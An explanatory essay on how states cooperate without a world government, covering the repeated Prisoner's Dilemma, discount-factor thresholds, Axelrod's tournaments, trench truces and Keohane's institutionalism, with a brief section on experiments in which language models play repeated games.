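# Cooperation between states without a world government: reciprocity, repeated dealings and unequal power

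## The problem and the basic game

States make agreements with one another about tariffs, borders, debts and weapons, but no government stands above them to enforce these agreements. A firm that breaks a contract can expect a court to make it pay, but a state that breaks a treaty faces only those consequences abroad that other states choose to impose. Political scientists call this absence of a common government anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder. Under anarchy, states have fought trade wars and agreed tariff truces, and have both raced to arm and signed treaties to limit arms. The puzzle is why they keep their bargains in some cases and not in others.

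In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that without a strong government to police them, selfish people would compete so ruthlessly that cooperation could not develop. The political scientist Axelrod (1984) reopened the question in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. States interested him partly because they have never had such a government above them. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asked which circumstances help states realise their common interests without a central authority. Oye described this as difficult because a sovereign state cannot give anyone else final control over its conduct, and so cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises. Both writers used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

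In this literature, states cooperate when their policies do not already fit together and they adjust them to what the others want. *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each state already does what suits the others by pursuing only its own interest. If states fail to adjust policies that do not fit together, the result is discord. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane 1985) uses the term "cooperation" in the same way.

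Suppose two governments each believe that low tariffs benefit whoever adopts them, whatever other countries do. Both will cut their tariffs and trade will grow, with or without a treaty. A long record of kept agreements is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity (answering good conduct with good and bad with bad) if the parties would have behaved the same way without them. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when two firms agree to fix prices and their customers pay more.

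### Two states and a tariff

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented around 1950. In the original story, the police hold two suspects, and each must choose, without knowing what the other will do, whether to inform on the other or stay silent. Axelrod applied the game to two industrial states that have put up barriers against each other's exports. Both would be better off if both lowered their barriers, but a state that lowers its own while the other keeps its barrier gets worse terms of trade, meaning that its exports buy fewer imports than before. Cooperating means choosing low tariffs, and defecting means choosing high ones. Each cell of the table gives State A's payoff first, then State B's, in Axelrod's points.

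| | State B: low tariffs | State B: high tariffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State A: low tariffs** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A: high tariffs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff T, the temptation, is the 5 points a state gets by keeping its tariffs high while the other side opens its market. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1, and S, the sucker's payoff, is the 0 a state gets if it opens its market alone.

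If State A expects State B to choose low tariffs, it can get 3 points by doing the same or 5 by keeping its own tariffs high. If it expects B to choose high tariffs, it can get 0 by lowering its tariffs or 1 by keeping them high. High tariffs give A more points in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice and also keeps its tariffs high, so each state gets 1 point when both could have had 3.

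Promises made beforehand do not help. The two trade ministers may swear to cut tariffs on the first of the month, but when the day comes each still faces the same payoffs, and nobody will fine the one who cheats. The outcome of a single play depends only on T being greater than R and P being greater than S, so if T were 500 instead of 5, both states would still choose high tariffs.

The full definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S. Here, R is 3 and the average is 2.5. Without this condition, two states could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

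The model does not require the two sides' payoffs to be the same size, or even in the same units. One government may count jobs while the other counts export earnings. Axelrod requires only that each side rank the outcomes T, R, P, S, from best to worst. He also assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. The case for reciprocity depends on this assumption, which is mild for trading states but may not be for military rivals.

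### Stag Hunt, Chicken and Deadlock

Changing the order of the four payoffs changes the problem and sometimes removes it. The table's orderings for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken come from Oye. For Deadlock he requires only that at least one side prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and for Harmony only that a state prefer cooperating alone to defecting alone, so the table gives one possible ordering for each. All five games use the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders.

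| Game | Order of payoffs | T | R | P | S | What a state does in a single play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | High tariffs, whatever it expects |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Whatever it expects the other to do |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | The opposite of what it expects the other to do |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | High tariffs, and it is content with the result |
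| Harmony | R > S > T > P | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Low tariffs, whatever it expects |

Stag Hunt takes its name from a group of hunters who have surrounded a stag. If all hold their places, all eat well. If one runs after a passing rabbit, he eats a little, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Each hunter prefers his share of the stag to the rabbit, so he leaves his place only if he fears that another hunter is about to. The trade equivalent is a pair of states that prefer open markets to any advantage they could gain by raising tariffs, perhaps because their factories depend on each other's parts. Each raises tariffs only if it expects the other to do so.

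In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both would rather swerve than crash. A tariff war fits this pattern if it would do so much damage that each state would rather tolerate the other's tariff than retaliate. This makes the threat of retaliation weaker than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cheated state gains by raising its own tariff, from 0 points to 1.

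A government's expectations about the other side therefore have opposite effects in these two games. If it expects the other side to choose low tariffs with probability p, the payoffs in the table make low tariffs in Stag Hunt worth 5p on average and high tariffs 1 + 2p, so low tariffs are better when p is above one third. In Chicken the two values are swapped, and low tariffs are better only when p is below one third. A government that trusts its partner has reason to open its market in Stag Hunt and to take advantage in Chicken. The gaps between payoffs, and not only their order, matter in both games when a government is unsure what the other will do. Oye remarks that only the order matters when a game is played once, which is right for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock but not for Stag Hunt and Chicken under this uncertainty.

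In Deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is nothing to negotiate. For example, two powers may both prefer an arms race to arms limits, and meeting again next year gives them no reason to change.

A change in payoffs can turn one game into another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited costs little, when exploiting others gains little, and when mutual cooperation brings much more than mutual defection. If R rises from 3 to 6 in the tariff game, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. Jervis was writing about security, where the steps one state takes to protect itself tend to make others less safe. He found that this problem eases when defence has the advantage over offence. In terms of the game, a surprise attack then gains less, and a state that shows restraint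 risks less.

These payoffs are the ones leaders perceive, and Axelrod and Keohane call perceptions "always significant and often decisive". A pure economic liberal believes that openness is best whatever other countries do, and so plays Harmony, though Oye notes that such people are rarer in trade ministries than on economics faculties. A believer in autarky, the doctrine that a country should supply its own needs, plays Deadlock. If one succeeded the other in office, the country would face its neighbours in a different game even if its economy had not changed. Oye draws other examples from his colleagues' work. John Ruggie traced how the spread of liberal economic ideas raised the benefit that governments saw in mutual openness, and Timothy McKeown found that downturns in the business cycle lowered it. In the SALT I arms talks, American negotiators in effect tried to change their Soviet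 counterparts' payoffs by teaching them the logic of mutual assured destruction.

This makes the models harder to test than they look in the tables. Harrison Wagner, another political scientist, warned that scholars reach too quickly for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oye turned the warning into a rule that scholars should suspect Deadlock before asking why states in conflict failed to realise a common interest, and suspect Harmony before asking how cooperating states overcame the temptation to cheat. In a single play, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock both produce high tariffs on both sides, so an observer who sees only the tariffs cannot tell which game the states were playing. An offer of mutual cuts that each side could check ought to distinguish the two, since a state in a Prisoner's Dilemma gains by accepting. But a refusal is still ambiguous, because a government that wants a deal may hold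 out for a better one.

### The weight of the future

The two states in the tariff game will normally deal with each other again, so a state that cheats this year may suffer for it next year. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round is worth relative to the present one. Axelrod gives two reasons why it is below 1. People value a gain less the longer they have to wait for it, and there is always some chance that no next round will come. A government that values a gain next year at 95 percent of the same gain today, and sees a 90 percent chance that the relationship will still exist by then, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

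The factor applies again with every further round. At 0.5, an endless tariff war at 1 point a round is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2, and endless open trade at 3 points a round is worth 6. At 0.9, the two sums are 10 and 30. In either case, a state gains 2 extra points by cheating a trusting partner in one round. So the more the future counts, the more a state risks for the same gain, and for any set of payoffs there is an exact threshold above which cheating on a partner who retaliates leaves a state worse off.

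Cooperation breaks down if both sides know which round is last. Both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Each can foresee this, so both also defect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Oye thinks this objection has limited force in world politics, where governments seldom know when the last round will come. Some leaders do have short horizons, though, and he suggests that one in a final term will discount the future more heavily than one who hopes for re-election.

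For a game to count as repeated, the players must meet again and the payoffs must stay roughly the same from round to round. Oye considers the second condition more demanding. Yearly military budgets meet it fairly well, since neither side's choice this year does much to change its options next year. A surprise attack when offence has the advantage fails to meet it because the attack changes what the victim can do afterwards. In Chicken, repetition can do harm, since a driver may refuse to swerve today to teach the other to swerve tomorrow.

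### Payoffs, the future and the number of players

Oye sums this up in three features that govern whether states cooperate: the payoffs, the number of players and the shadow of the future. The last phrase, which he took from Axelrod, means the weight that expected later dealings have on a choice made now. States can sometimes alter these features. For example, if a deal exchanges thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil, the side that moves second is tempted to keep both the money and the oil. The parties can reduce that temptation by splitting the deal into a series of payments and deliveries.

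Cooperation gets harder as the number of states grows, for several reasons. It takes longer to find terms that suit every government, and it becomes more likely that one of them cares little about the future or cannot control its own ministries. Retaliation is also harder to aim. Between two states it falls on the offender, but among twenty it may fall on everybody, and the innocent then retaliate in turn. Oye's example is the alliance system of 1914, in which striking back at one member meant striking at all of them. This is less of a problem in trade than in most fields, because a government can open its market to one country and close it to another. An embargo on selling a dangerous technology is much more fragile, because a single supplier that keeps selling can undo it. The usual remedy is to cooperate in a smaller group, but this also yields smaller gains.

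So far, a breakdown has hurt both sides equally, but Axelrod's conditions do not require this. A large economy may rank the four outcomes in the usual order and still lose little when a small partner's retaliation moves it from mutual cooperation (R) to mutual defection (P). Scholars disagree about what, if anything, then makes the large economy keep its commitments.

Those who follow Axelrod argue that cooperation does not require equality. If states value the future enough, even a small repeated loss will outweigh the gain from cheating once, and a simple rule such as tit for tat, which repeats the other side's last move, can sustain the bargain. Keohane and other institutionalists look to regimes, the rules and procedures that states accept in one area of their relations. He argues that regimes need not decay when the dominant state that helped to create them declines, so something besides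 its power must sustain them. Realists are more doubtful, because in their view a strong state keeps a bargain for as long as it benefits. Kenneth Waltz used the Stag Hunt to illustrate how states under anarchy fail to achieve interests they share.

A more specific claim is that reciprocity works only between rough equals, because the weaker side must be able to hurt the stronger one enough for it to notice. John Conybeare's study of trade wars, published alongside Oye's essay, lends this some support: unequal power at first hindered cooperation between France and Italy in the late nineteenth century. Other scholars argue that even a dominant state has reasons to honour agreements with states that could never punish it, because it wants things it cannot easily take by force, such as willing partners and a reputation for keeping its word.

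## The case that repeated dealings are enough

In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), the political theorist Michael Taylor disputed Hobbes's argument that cooperation requires a state. He studied people who face the same dilemma repeatedly, and concluded that each can have good reason to cooperate as long as the others do, even with nobody to enforce the arrangement. Axelrod and Oye applied the idea to states, which are few, last a long time and cannot move away from one another. Neither assumes goodwill or trust between governments. The next round only has to matter enough to each government, and the payoffs determine how much is enough.

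### How much the future has to count

Take the tariff game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and write δ for the discount factor. Suppose State B follows the harshest rule open to it, which game theorists call permanent retaliation or the grim trigger. B keeps its tariffs low until State A raises its own, then keeps them high forever, whatever A does. A can expect one of two streams of points, depending on whether it raises its tariffs.

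- If A cooperates in every round, it gets R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- If A cheats now, it gets T once. B's tariffs then stay high, so A does best to keep its own high too, and it gets P in every later round. This adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cheating does not pay if R/(1 − δ) is at least T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, which rearranges to

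δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the tariff payoffs this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. By cheating, A gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, all the later rounds together count exactly as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss are equal. Waiting does not help A, because it faces the same choice in round ten as in round one. B's threat is also believable, since high tariffs are B's best reply once it expects high tariffs from A.

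No rule can sustain cooperation at a lower discount factor than permanent retaliation can, because B's heaviest penalty is permanent mutual defection. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, therefore uses permanent retaliation to identify the minimum condition for any conditional cooperation. If the two sides' payoffs differ, so do their minimum discount factors, and the dispute over unequal power begins with this difference.

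### Why tit for tat needs more patience

Tit for tat punishes a defection only until the offender cooperates again. A state can therefore cheat, take its punishment, and cheat again. Because tit for tat looks back only one round, Axelrod needed to test it against just two patterns of cheating: defecting always, and defecting every other round. Defecting always gives the same stream as before and the same threshold of 0.5. Defecting every other round gives T, S, T, S and so on, which adds up to (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good if T + δS ≤ R + δR, and so if

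δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the tariff payoffs, this is 2/3, or about 0.67. Tit for tat deters both patterns only if the discount factor reaches the higher of the two thresholds. The table shows the total value to State A of three courses of action against a partner that plays tit for tat.

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect every other round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
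| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

At 0.6, permanent retaliation would keep A honest and tit for tat would not.

Another weakness of tit for tat is that the victim may do better by not retaliating. Suppose A cheats once at a discount factor of 0.9 and both sides then copy each other's last move. B retaliates while A cooperates, A retaliates for the retaliation, and the exchange never ends. B gets 26.3 points from this but 30 from ignoring the offence, so a calculating B ignores it, and a calculating A can predict this. The remedy is for the offender to accept one round of retaliation without answering it. B then gets 5 points and a return to cooperation, worth 32 in all, so B has reason to retaliate. A gets 27 by accepting the penalty and 25.3 by delaying it for a round, so A has reason to accept. Game theorists call this contrite tit for tat, and the discount factor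 needed to deter the first offence is still 0.67. Axelrod gave governments similar advice, writing that the side that defected first could recognise the other's response as a response and leave it unanswered.

### Axelrod's tournaments

These thresholds apply when a state knows which rule its partner follows. Usually it does not, and no rule is best against every partner. A state does best to defect against a partner that always defects, but to keep cooperating with one that would respond to a single defection by defecting forever.

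To find out which strategies do well against a variety of others, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Fourteen entries came from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so 200 rounds of mutual cooperation gave each side 600 points and 200 rounds of mutual defection gave each side 200. Tit for tat, the simplest program, won with an average of 504 points per game. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it.

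The programs that did well were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. Axelrod called these programs nice. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages between 472 and 504, and the best of the others averaged 401. JOSS, one of the others, played tit for tat with an occasional unprovoked defection. In a game against tit for tat, its first such defection, in round 6, set off a chain of alternating retaliation, and another in round 25 locked both programs into mutual defection until the end. JOSS won that game by 241 points to 236, when each could have had about 600.

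For a second tournament, Axelrod sent out his analysis of the first and received 62 entries from six countries. Each round had a 0.346 percent chance of being the last, so no program could plan for the end. Only Rapoport submitted tit for tat, and it won again, with an average score of 434.73 against 433.88 for the runner-up. The games averaged 151 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would each have averaged 453. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered a rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row, which would have won the first tournament. It came 24th, partly because a program called TESTER looked for opponents that were slow to retaliate and defected against them every other round. Axelrod concluded that tit for tat did well because it never defected first, retaliated at once, forgave quickly and was easy for others to recognise.

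Permanent retaliation, the strongest deterrent in theory, came 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it was the worst of the 39 nice entries. Axelrod points out that it could not announce its threat in advance. An opponent that defected once to test its response therefore triggered the retaliation without warning, and both then defected for the rest of the game.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that tit for tat's victory owed much to the tournament's format. Amnon Rapoport (not the Rapoport who submitted tit for tat) had co-written the entry that came sixth in 1980. He and his colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, sending the three group winners to a final each time. Tit for tat won 11.0 percent of these tournaments,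 while the original runner-up won 30.0 percent and Amnon Rapoport's own program won 24.8 percent. Tit for tat came last when they counted pairwise victories, because it can never outscore its opponent in a match.

The second complaint is weaker than the first. Axelrod had already noted that a player who cares only about beating its opponent is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma and should always defect. Whether states care mainly about relative gains is a separate question, which realists raise. But the regrouped tournaments kept the original scoring, and they do undermine the claim that tit for tat in particular is the rule to follow. Niceness still had an advantage, since the eight nice programs won 99.7 percent of these tournaments.

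### Known last rounds

The scores also bear on the objection that cooperation unravels backward from a known final round. In the first tournament everyone knew that round 200 was the last. The original runner-up and Amnon Rapoport's program each scored 600 points against tit for tat, which scored 595. These scores match 198 rounds of mutual cooperation, followed by one side defecting in round 199 and both defecting in round 200. Between nice programs, those few points are nearly all there is to gain, which helps to explain why the two did so well in the regrouped finals.

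A known ending tempted experts to cheat only at the very end, not from the first round as the backward reasoning implies. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson offered an explanation in 1982. If each side thinks there is even a small chance that the other is a committed tit for tat player, it gains by cooperating until late in the game, because defecting early would lose it many profitable rounds.

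Among governments, a more common problem than a known last round is that one side may come to think the other will not last. Axelrod quotes Julius Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies abandoned him because they thought his prospects hopeless. Axelrod also warns against trying to bankrupt a rival power. Japan, facing American sanctions and expecting to grow weaker, attacked Pearl Harbor rather than wait. Both cases fit the formula, since doubt about the future can push the discount factor below 0.67, where tit for tat no longer deters defection.

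### Mistakes and noise

The derivations above also assume that each side sees correctly what the other did. But states misread each other, and their agencies do things that leaders did not order. Between two tit for tat players, one such error starts the same alternating retaliation that JOSS's unprovoked defections set off. A second error may end it or turn it into mutual defection. If errors are rare but the game is long, the players on average both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, alternate in half and both defect in a quarter. They then score 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

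Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misread each move. Players defected much more, but tit for tat still came first because most of its rivals were worse at recovering from these errors. This result comes from only one set of entrants, and later work found better rules for noisy conditions.

Generous tit for tat sometimes overlooks a defection. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes a version that does so one time in ten. Suppose a state overlooks a defection with probability g, and a very patient partner cheats every other round. Over two rounds the partner gets 5 points for cheating, then 3 if the state overlooks it and 0 if not, for an average total of 5 + 3g. It would get 6 by cooperating in both rounds, so it gains by cheating only if g is above one third. Below that, a state can forgive often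 enough to end most accidental feuds without encouraging deliberate cheating.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 points, and changes it otherwise. After an accidental defection between two such players, the offender has earned 5 and defects again, while the victim has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point, both switch, and cooperation resumes. Despite this quick recovery, the rule is a poor deterrent with these payoffs. A player who cheats deliberately gets 5 points and then 1 before cooperation resumes. Two rounds of cooperation also earn 6 points, but the cheat gets most of them sooner. If mutual cooperation earned each player 4 points instead of 3, the rule would deter cheating at any discount factor above one third.

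Axelrod recommended that governments respond slightly below the level of the provocation. He cited a proposal by the security scholar Richard Betts that the United States should send one division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised. A response of that size still penalises the other side, and if each response is smaller than the last, the exchange dies out.

### Can a less cooperative rule take over?

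A different worry is that cooperation can break down over many generations of players. Axelrod tested whether a rule would last by checking whether a newcomer with another rule could outscore the existing players. Above the threshold, no newcomer can outscore tit for tat players, but one can match them. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state that cooperates unconditionally gets the same 30 points as everyone else, so such states can multiply by chance. A persistent defector gets 50 points from each of them and only 14 from each tit for tat player. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population, a defector averages more than 30 points and can spread.

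Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that if the future counts heavily, no fixed rule is safe against every possible mixture of invaders. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak later found, however, that nice, retaliatory rules such as tit for tat withstand larger invasions than any others.

The theorem matters less for a couple of hundred states that choose their policies deliberately than for a large population of animals or firms, but it still describes a risk that governments would recognise. After decades without a violation, a state may let its capacity to retaliate decay, and nobody will notice until another state tests it.

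### The folk theorem

Repetition can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they had long suspected it and nobody could say who thought of it first. James Friedman proved a version in 1971. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the single game, by threatening to play that equilibrium after any breach. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result to harsher threats. The other players can hold a cheat to its minmax payoff, the lowest they can force on a player who responds as well as it can, and then reward those who lost by punishing. For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's proof also assumes that the players' interests do not coincide too closely.

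In the tariff game the minmax payoff is 1, the same as P, since a state can always get at least 1 point by keeping its own tariffs high. So any average above 1 point each is possible if the payoffs allow it, including in lopsided bargains. Suppose State B always keeps its tariffs low, while A does so only every other round, and any departure from this pattern brings permanent retaliation. A then averages 4 points and B 1.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, neither gains by departing. B dislikes the arrangement, but if it departed it would then get only 1 point a round permanently.

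The theorem therefore supports the claim that states can cooperate under anarchy, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, because a state gains nothing by cooperating alone. Two states that expect to deal with each other for a long time, and would both gain from trade, may still continue a tariff war because each correctly expects the other to do so.

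Axelrod argued that a few cooperators can get a foothold if they deal with each other often enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, persistent defectors get 10 points from each other. A tit for tat player gets 9 from a defector, because it loses the first round, and 30 from another tit for tat player. It therefore does better than the defectors around it if more than one in 21 of its dealings (about 5 percent) is with other tit for tat players. Defectors don't gain the same advantage from clustering. If a lone defector cannot invade an established population of players who are never the first to defect, a cluster of defectors cannot either. Cooperation can therefore spread from a small group, such as a trading bloc, but someone must cooperate first, and the argument assumes that governments copy or learn from what works for others.

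### Restraint in the trenches

The best-known historical evidence for the theory comes from the Western Front. Axelrod relied on the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Between large battles, opposing units often avoided hurting each other. Ashworth estimated that this happened in about a third of British tours in the trenches.

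Axelrod treated opposing battalions as the players, each with about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards. In his account, each did better in the short run by shooting to kill, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous in a major attack, but both preferred quiet to constant mutual fire. The same units faced each other for long periods, so each had reason to keep the quiet going. Restraint began around shared mealtimes late in 1914 and during spells of bad weather. Headquarters soon suppressed open truces with courts martial, so soldiers relied on tacit ones. They maintained these by retaliating visibly, often with two or three shots for one. German snipers showed what they could do by firing at cottage walls until they had cut a hole. When battalions rotated, about every eight days, the men leaving explained the local understandings to the men arriving. The system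 broke down when commanders ordered raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could not fake a raid, because prisoners or casualties showed headquarters whether one had taken place, and each raid brought another in return.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that trench warfare was never a Prisoner's Dilemma. In his view an ordinary soldier gained nothing by shooting, which only exposed him to return fire, so restraint needs no special explanation. The evidence is partly against him, because soldiers describe a good deal of retaliation, which nobody would have needed if quiet had been each side's best course whatever the other did. But they might also have retaliated in a Stag Hunt, where each side prefers quiet as long as the other keeps quiet. Telling the two games apart requires knowing whether a battalion wanted to shoot at an enemy that was holding its fire. Axelrod infers from the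 military situation that it did, but the letters he quotes are mostly about avoiding harm.

The truces are good evidence that armed enemies can keep a bargain with no common authority over them, but soldiers made these bargains, and their governments had none. The high commands on both sides wanted to wear the enemy down, and their generals broke up the truces. Axelrod grants that for the high commands the war was close to a contest in which one side's loss was the other's gain.

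### Testing the shadow of the future

If the theory is right, people should cooperate more when another round is more likely. Researchers can test this by setting the probability and telling the players what it is. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, also removed doubt about what the other side would do. Their subjects played 24 repeated games against a computer that they knew would retaliate permanently after a defection. The chance of another round ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, and the payoffs put the threshold for cooperation at 0.5. Subjects cooperated in 9.5 percent of first rounds at the lowest chance and 76 percent at the highest.

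People followed the incentive only roughly. Under the best policy, they would have cooperated at the start of a third of the games, but they did so in 48 percent. Many then defected too early, apparently trying to guess the last round and defect in it. Just over half cooperated at least once after defecting, which can never help against permanent retaliation.

People respond less to the chance of another round when they play each other instead of a computer. Duffy and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the other player. Under the tariff payoffs, a state that thinks its partner is equally likely to be a defector or to follow permanent retaliation should cooperate only if the chance of another round is above 0.6, rather than 0.5, because it may lose the first round with no later gain.

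Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a similar test on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They entered models in tournaments against ten standard programs. Each game had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after any round (continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25). After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well gained places in the population of 24 and the others lost them. For two of the 2024 and 2025 models, the table gives the share of moves on which each cooperated.

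| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25 percent | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75 percent | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Google's model behaved as the theory predicts, and in the shortest games it grew from 2 places to 16. The OpenAI model cooperated most when it had least to gain from cooperating, and it disappeared. Tit for tat never held more than three places in any of the six tournaments that included it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may explain some of these shifts, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall to 2.2 percent.

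Newer models also responded unevenly. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, varied the chance that the game would end after each round from 1 to 50 percent. As that chance rose, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 cooperated less, while models from Anthropic and Meta did not react. In games of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and no model defected earlier.

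Axelrod remarked that researchers had analysed no more than a few dozen choices by real political and economic leaders, because such dealings move slowly and circumstances change in between. Laboratory experiments supply thousands of choices under known conditions, so their results could seriously undermine the theory. If people who know the exact odds of another round ignored them, nobody should expect governments to respond to odds they have to guess. The students did respond, so the theory passed this test. But unlike any foreign ministry, they had the payoffs printed in front of them, and the experimenter had made sure that the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiments therefore support the direction of the effect but not its size, and they do not show whether a given pair of states is playing this game at all.

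Games between language models are weaker evidence about states, because the models have learned from texts that discuss this game and their choices depend heavily on how the task is worded. When Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to try to get more points than the other player, four of the five switched to defecting in every round, although the payoffs had not changed.

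## The case that institutions make reciprocity work

Unlike the students in the laboratory, governments have to find out the payoffs and the odds of another round themselves, often from other governments that have reasons to mislead them. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane accepts the realist assumption that states pursue only their own advantage, but argues that they will still build institutions because many bargains that would benefit everyone never happen without them.

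### Why good bargains fail

Keohane starts from an argument the economist Ronald Coase made in 1960. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at the laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 on indoor drying. If the laundry has a legal right to compensation, the factory cleans up. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry pays it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both gain. The soot stops in either case, and the law affects only who bears the cost.

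If states could bargain like this, they would never miss a mutual gain, and any remaining conflict would come from incompatible interests, as in Deadlock. But Coase's theorem requires clear legal liability, perfect information and free negotiation, and world politics has none of these. Keohane concludes that states will often miss bargains that would benefit them all, and that they can gain by creating institutions that partly supply the missing conditions.

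He considers information the most important part. In 1970 George Akerlof showed how ignorance can spoil the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers do not, so buyers offer less and owners of good cars may refuse to sell. Similarly, a government considering a treaty knows less than its partner about whether the partner will comply, so it discounts the partner's promises, even honest ones.

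Secrecy is therefore a handicap in making agreements. American officials often complained about leaks, but Keohane points out that foreign governments could also see how much support a proposed deal had in Washington, a reassurance that a closed bureaucracy cannot offer. He concedes that an open government may look too incoherent to carry out what its leaders promise.

### What a regime changes

Keohane compares regimes to the tacit understandings among a few large firms, which no court will uphold but which let each firm predict what the others will do. He does not expect regimes to enforce anything, but they make some bargains easier to reach and others harder.

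His main example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that set the rules for most trade between market economies until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. Once governments had agreed on its principles, they did not have to renegotiate them for every product. They had regular meetings and a secretariat, and adding another issue took less effort than settling it separately. A government that made a discriminatory side deal was now breaking a rule, which gave its partners a justification for retaliating.

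Regimes also let governments trade a concession on one matter for a favour on another. The political scientist Charles Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), mentions that the United States in effect gave several European states trade concessions in exchange for Japan's entry into the GATT.

These links also give governments a reason to comply when a rule works against them. Suppose manufacturers of nuts and bolts press their government for import quotas that the GATT forbids. The quotas may be worth having if the government considers them in isolation, which Keohane calls "myopic self-interest". But the same government wants foreign markets to open to its country's semiconductors, and breaking the rule on bolts would make that harder. So a government that cares only about its own gains may still refuse the quotas.

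Keohane considers three consequences that might deter a state from breaking a rule, and has doubts about two of them, retaliation and bad precedent. Retaliation also harms the state that carries it out, and if a breach hurts many countries slightly, none has much reason to act. When he wrote, GATT members had used the treaty's retaliation provisions only once, without effect. The WTO's later awards are a better test of retaliation. Fear of setting a bad precedent won't restrain a government much either, because the government weighs its gain only against the harm the precedent would do to itself.

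Reputation works better because the offender bears the loss. Governments choose partners and set terms partly on the basis of past conduct. But Keohane cites Philip Heymann's point that concern for reputation keeps a state to its word only if others can see what it does and can still retaliate effectively. This limit is very important when a state is too strong to punish.

Lipson adds that linking issues across regimes is harder in practice because a different bureaucracy, with its own interests, manages a country's part in each one. This strengthens the link between today's trade talks and next year's, but weakens the link between trade and, say, fishing rights. Keohane partly agrees, since in his account governments find it much easier to link issues inside one regime than across several.

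### Outlasting the power that built them

The United States led the creation of the postwar trade and monetary regimes. By the early 1980s its share of the world's material resources had shrunk, and hegemonic stability theory implied that cooperation should collapse as American dominance faded. Keohane argues in response that regimes are easier to maintain than to create.

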